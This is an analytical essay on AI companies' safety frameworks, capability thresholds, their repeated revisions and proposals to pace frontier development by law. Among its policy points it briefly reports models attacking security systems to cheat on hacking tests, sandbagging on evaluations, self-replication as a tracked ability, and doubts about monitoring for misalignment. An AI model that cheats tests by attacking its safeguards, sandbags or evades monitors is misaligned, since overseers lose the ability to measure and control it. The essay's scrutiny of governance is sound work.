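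However, the company that wanted to release Astra also wrote the safety standard and, 25 days after raising the alarm, decided that Astra had met it. Its capacity to make that judgement is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The hack also exposed a gap in the thresholds, because OpenAI had not placed the models that attacked Hugging Face at Critical. Capability thresholds measure what a model can do, but the danger also depends on what it tends to do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off. Astra never did in these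 tests, although its abilities made it the more dangerous model.

One of OpenAI's new rules deals with behaviour directly and is better designed than the threshold. If monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This resembles the 15-minute rule for nuclear operators but is stricter in one respect, because uncertainty leads to a pause as well as a telephone call.

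### Promises changed before they applied

Companies have repeatedly revised their frameworks shortly before a commitment would have bound them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its changes.

| Date | Change | The company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic no longer requires stronger safeguards for a model that can survive and copy itself online, only more testing | At the level first considered, this ability does not need them |
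| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion and adds its clause about rivals | Persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm; a careless rival would raise the risk anyway |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic's ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger is many users getting past its safeguards |
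| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause regardless of what others do | A lone pause could leave the least careful developers in front |

Anthropic first used ASL-3 eight days after narrowing its security standard and 52 days after dropping its promise about tests for the next level. The timing looks bad, but it could also be innocent, because people read a rule most carefully when they are about to apply it. Anthropic's reason for excluding insiders from the standard is at least specific enough for outsiders to dispute.

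In OpenAI's April 2025 revision, the clause about rivals mattered more than the change to the risk limit. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing a "high risk" one with precautions. That change was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. A highly capable model with good enough safeguards could already have met it.

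The revision of February 2026 changed a central commitment of Anthropic's policy. The original required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer. In the new version, Anthropic makes recommendations for the whole industry but adds that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy tied each level of ability to safeguards meant to keep the risk acceptable. Earlier versions already let Anthropic relax its safeguards in response to a reckless rival, but pausing was the default.

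Anthropic argues that if one developer stops and others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An example with invented figures shows why this argument has some merit. Suppose four companies are each building a dangerous model, and there is a 4% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $40 billion. Pausing would cost each company $5 billion. If all four paused, they would remove the danger, avoiding $40 billion in expected losses at a total cost of $20 billion. If only one paused, it would remove just a tenth of the danger, avoiding $4 billion in expected losses at a cost of $5 billion. Even a company that cared about everyone's losses as much as its own would not pause alone.

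The conclusion depends on that tenth, and nobody knows the true figure. A pause by a leading company might also persuade others to follow or make it easier for a government to act. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up a commitment because of a conflict it only expected. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless.

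That goes too far, because the rewritten policy also added regular public risk reports and a route to outside review. If a decision to continue relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board, must both approve it. Anthropic must also publish its reasoning, with some redactions. This is a reasonable procedure for overriding a threshold, and Anthropic could have adopted it while keeping the pause as the default.

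### Why abilities are hard to measure

An AI test can stop being useful within months, unlike a river gauge, which works as well in its tenth flood as in its first. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows only that the model's ability is at or above the top of the scale. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a private version from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

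Some thresholds have no direct test. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was a model able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, the company wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, its rewritten policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. The new policy also required Anthropic to report on the risk of sabotage by less capable models, so the change was not simply a retreat.

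The higher threshold has been hard to define too. A model crosses it if AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress, which Anthropic illustrates with numbers. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, together they improve ninefold. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one:

9 × 9 = 81

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. For example, if the rate of progress would have halved without AI, but AI kept it at its old level, AI would account for half of the progress and the threshold would still not be crossed. Anthropic's reason is that the trend might continue instead of accelerating, because other factors could keep slowing it.

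OpenAI's equivalent threshold may be confirmed too late to be useful. One sign of Critical self-improvement is a generation of progress about every four weeks, sustained for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have advanced about three generations before it could confirm this sign. The other sign, a superhuman research scientist, could appear earlier, but identifying it would require more judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, similarly points out that the High threshold for hacking requires a model to automate attacks, although a model might greatly strengthen human attackers before it can work alone.

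Models can also behave differently when being tested. OpenAI's framework covers "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a test than it would in real use. The remedy is to find tests that overcome sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability, though that limit is a guess.

In a review published on 20 October 2026, METR examined how well Anthropic had handled such problems. Anthropic had judged that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals of their own. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the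 public version made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared. If the models' limited ability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as new models become more capable.

### What can change in 90 days

METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR measures it largely on software tasks. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

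If the trend continues, the horizon grows over *t* months by a factor of

2^(*t* / 3.6)

In 90 days, or about 0.82 doublings, a horizon of 27 hours would grow 1.77 times (2^0.82), to about 48 hours. Over six months, the longest interval between Anthropic's regular risk reports, it would grow 3.2 times, to about 86 hours.

This suggests how early a warning has to come. A company that tests every 90 days would have to raise the alarm at about 57% of the time horizon it considers dangerous to avoid crossing that threshold between tests. If it tested every six months, it would have to do so at 32%. Anthropic's first policy contained a buffer of this kind, measured in computing power, but the company removed it in October 2024 because the science was too immature to determine how large it should be. The company promises an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, which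 helps if someone recognises the jump in capability in time.

Several dangerous abilities depend on carrying out long tasks without help, so as time horizons lengthen, a threshold that looks distant at one test may be close at the next. But a longer time horizon does not automatically make a model dangerous, since a model that can work on software for two days may still be no use to someone making a pathogen.

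### Putting thresholds into law

California already requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and justify any material change. The EU's code of practice asks for something similar. Under both, the companies choose most of the thresholds. Anthropic calls its main policy voluntary and deals with legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI also keeps its *Frontier Governance Framework* separate from its better-known framework. A company might therefore abandon a well-known promise without breaking any law.

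On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

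OpenAI supports the general aim. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. It admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI endorses collective action by developers combined with government intervention, but leaves specific proposals on pacing for later.

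A compulsory wait would address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, at least among companies under the same law. How much it would slow progress depends on how often developers build new models. If a generation takes 180 days and a 90-day wait is added, the same progress takes 270 days, and a doubling that took 3.6 months takes 5.4. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait.

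There are several objections to Amodei's plan:

- **Rivals abroad would not have to wait.** If American developers were six months ahead, two 90-day waits could use up their lead. This is the strongest argument for an international agreement, and for letting officials shorten a wait when they have evidence that a foreign developer is about to catch up.
- **Somebody has to define "much stronger".** If the rule applied only when a model doubled the previous time horizon, a developer could make two steps of 1.9 times each and reach 3.6 times without waiting. The law should measure from the last model that passed a full review.
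- **The rules might protect large companies.** David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Compulsory assessments could indeed burden small developers. The wait itself would fall mainly on whoever was in front, which makes it an odd way for leading companies to protect themselves.
- **Ninety days may be too short.** METR's review appeared 81 days after the end of July, the month that Anthropic's assessment described. Even then METR could not confidently confirm the conclusion. A wait that ends automatically gives evaluators time but doesn't require anyone to be satisfied.

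Thresholds written into a statute would also go out of date. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in less than three years, and some of the changes corrected mistakes. Congress could instead require thresholds, reviews and a halt by default, and let a regulator set the levels. Companies would still propose changes but could not approve them, and a weaker threshold would not apply to a model already in training.

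### Where the comparison with storms and reactors fails

Lee County could use a 10% chance of six feet of water as a trigger because forecasters have tracked many storms and can check how often their forecasts were right. Nobody can calculate a similar probability for AI. OpenAI had designated only one model as Critical by September 2026, and there has been no AI catastrophe from which to estimate how often a model at that level would cause one. AI thresholds therefore specify what a model can do, but not the probability of harm that the cost-loss rule requires.

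With AI, people also disagree about the harm itself. Experts may agree on a model's test score but disagree about whether a novice could use the model's advice to build a working weapon. Lee County's officials disagreed about where Hurricane Ian would go, but they all knew what ten feet of seawater does to a house. A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. A reactor's temperature gauge can break, but measuring the reactor does not change how it behaves.

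Unlike a county facing a storm, AI developers can stop making the hazard, but they earn money by continuing. Nuclear operators do too, but a regulator can take away their licences, whereas AI companies write their own thresholds and can change them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in August 2026, when OpenAI was pausing some work and Anthropic was explaining why it did not need to. OpenAI's pause shows that profit doesn't determine every decision, but profit does affect how much risk a company is likely to accept.

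Suppose delaying a model's release would cost a company $1 billion and prevent a possible disaster that would cost the world $100 billion. If the company's owners count only their own losses, which can't exceed the $10 billion the company is worth, they will want to delay only if the chance of disaster is above 10%. For society as a whole, delay is worthwhile if the chance is above 1%. Between 1% and 10%, the company would release a model that the public should want it to hold back, even if its managers had estimated the danger honestly.
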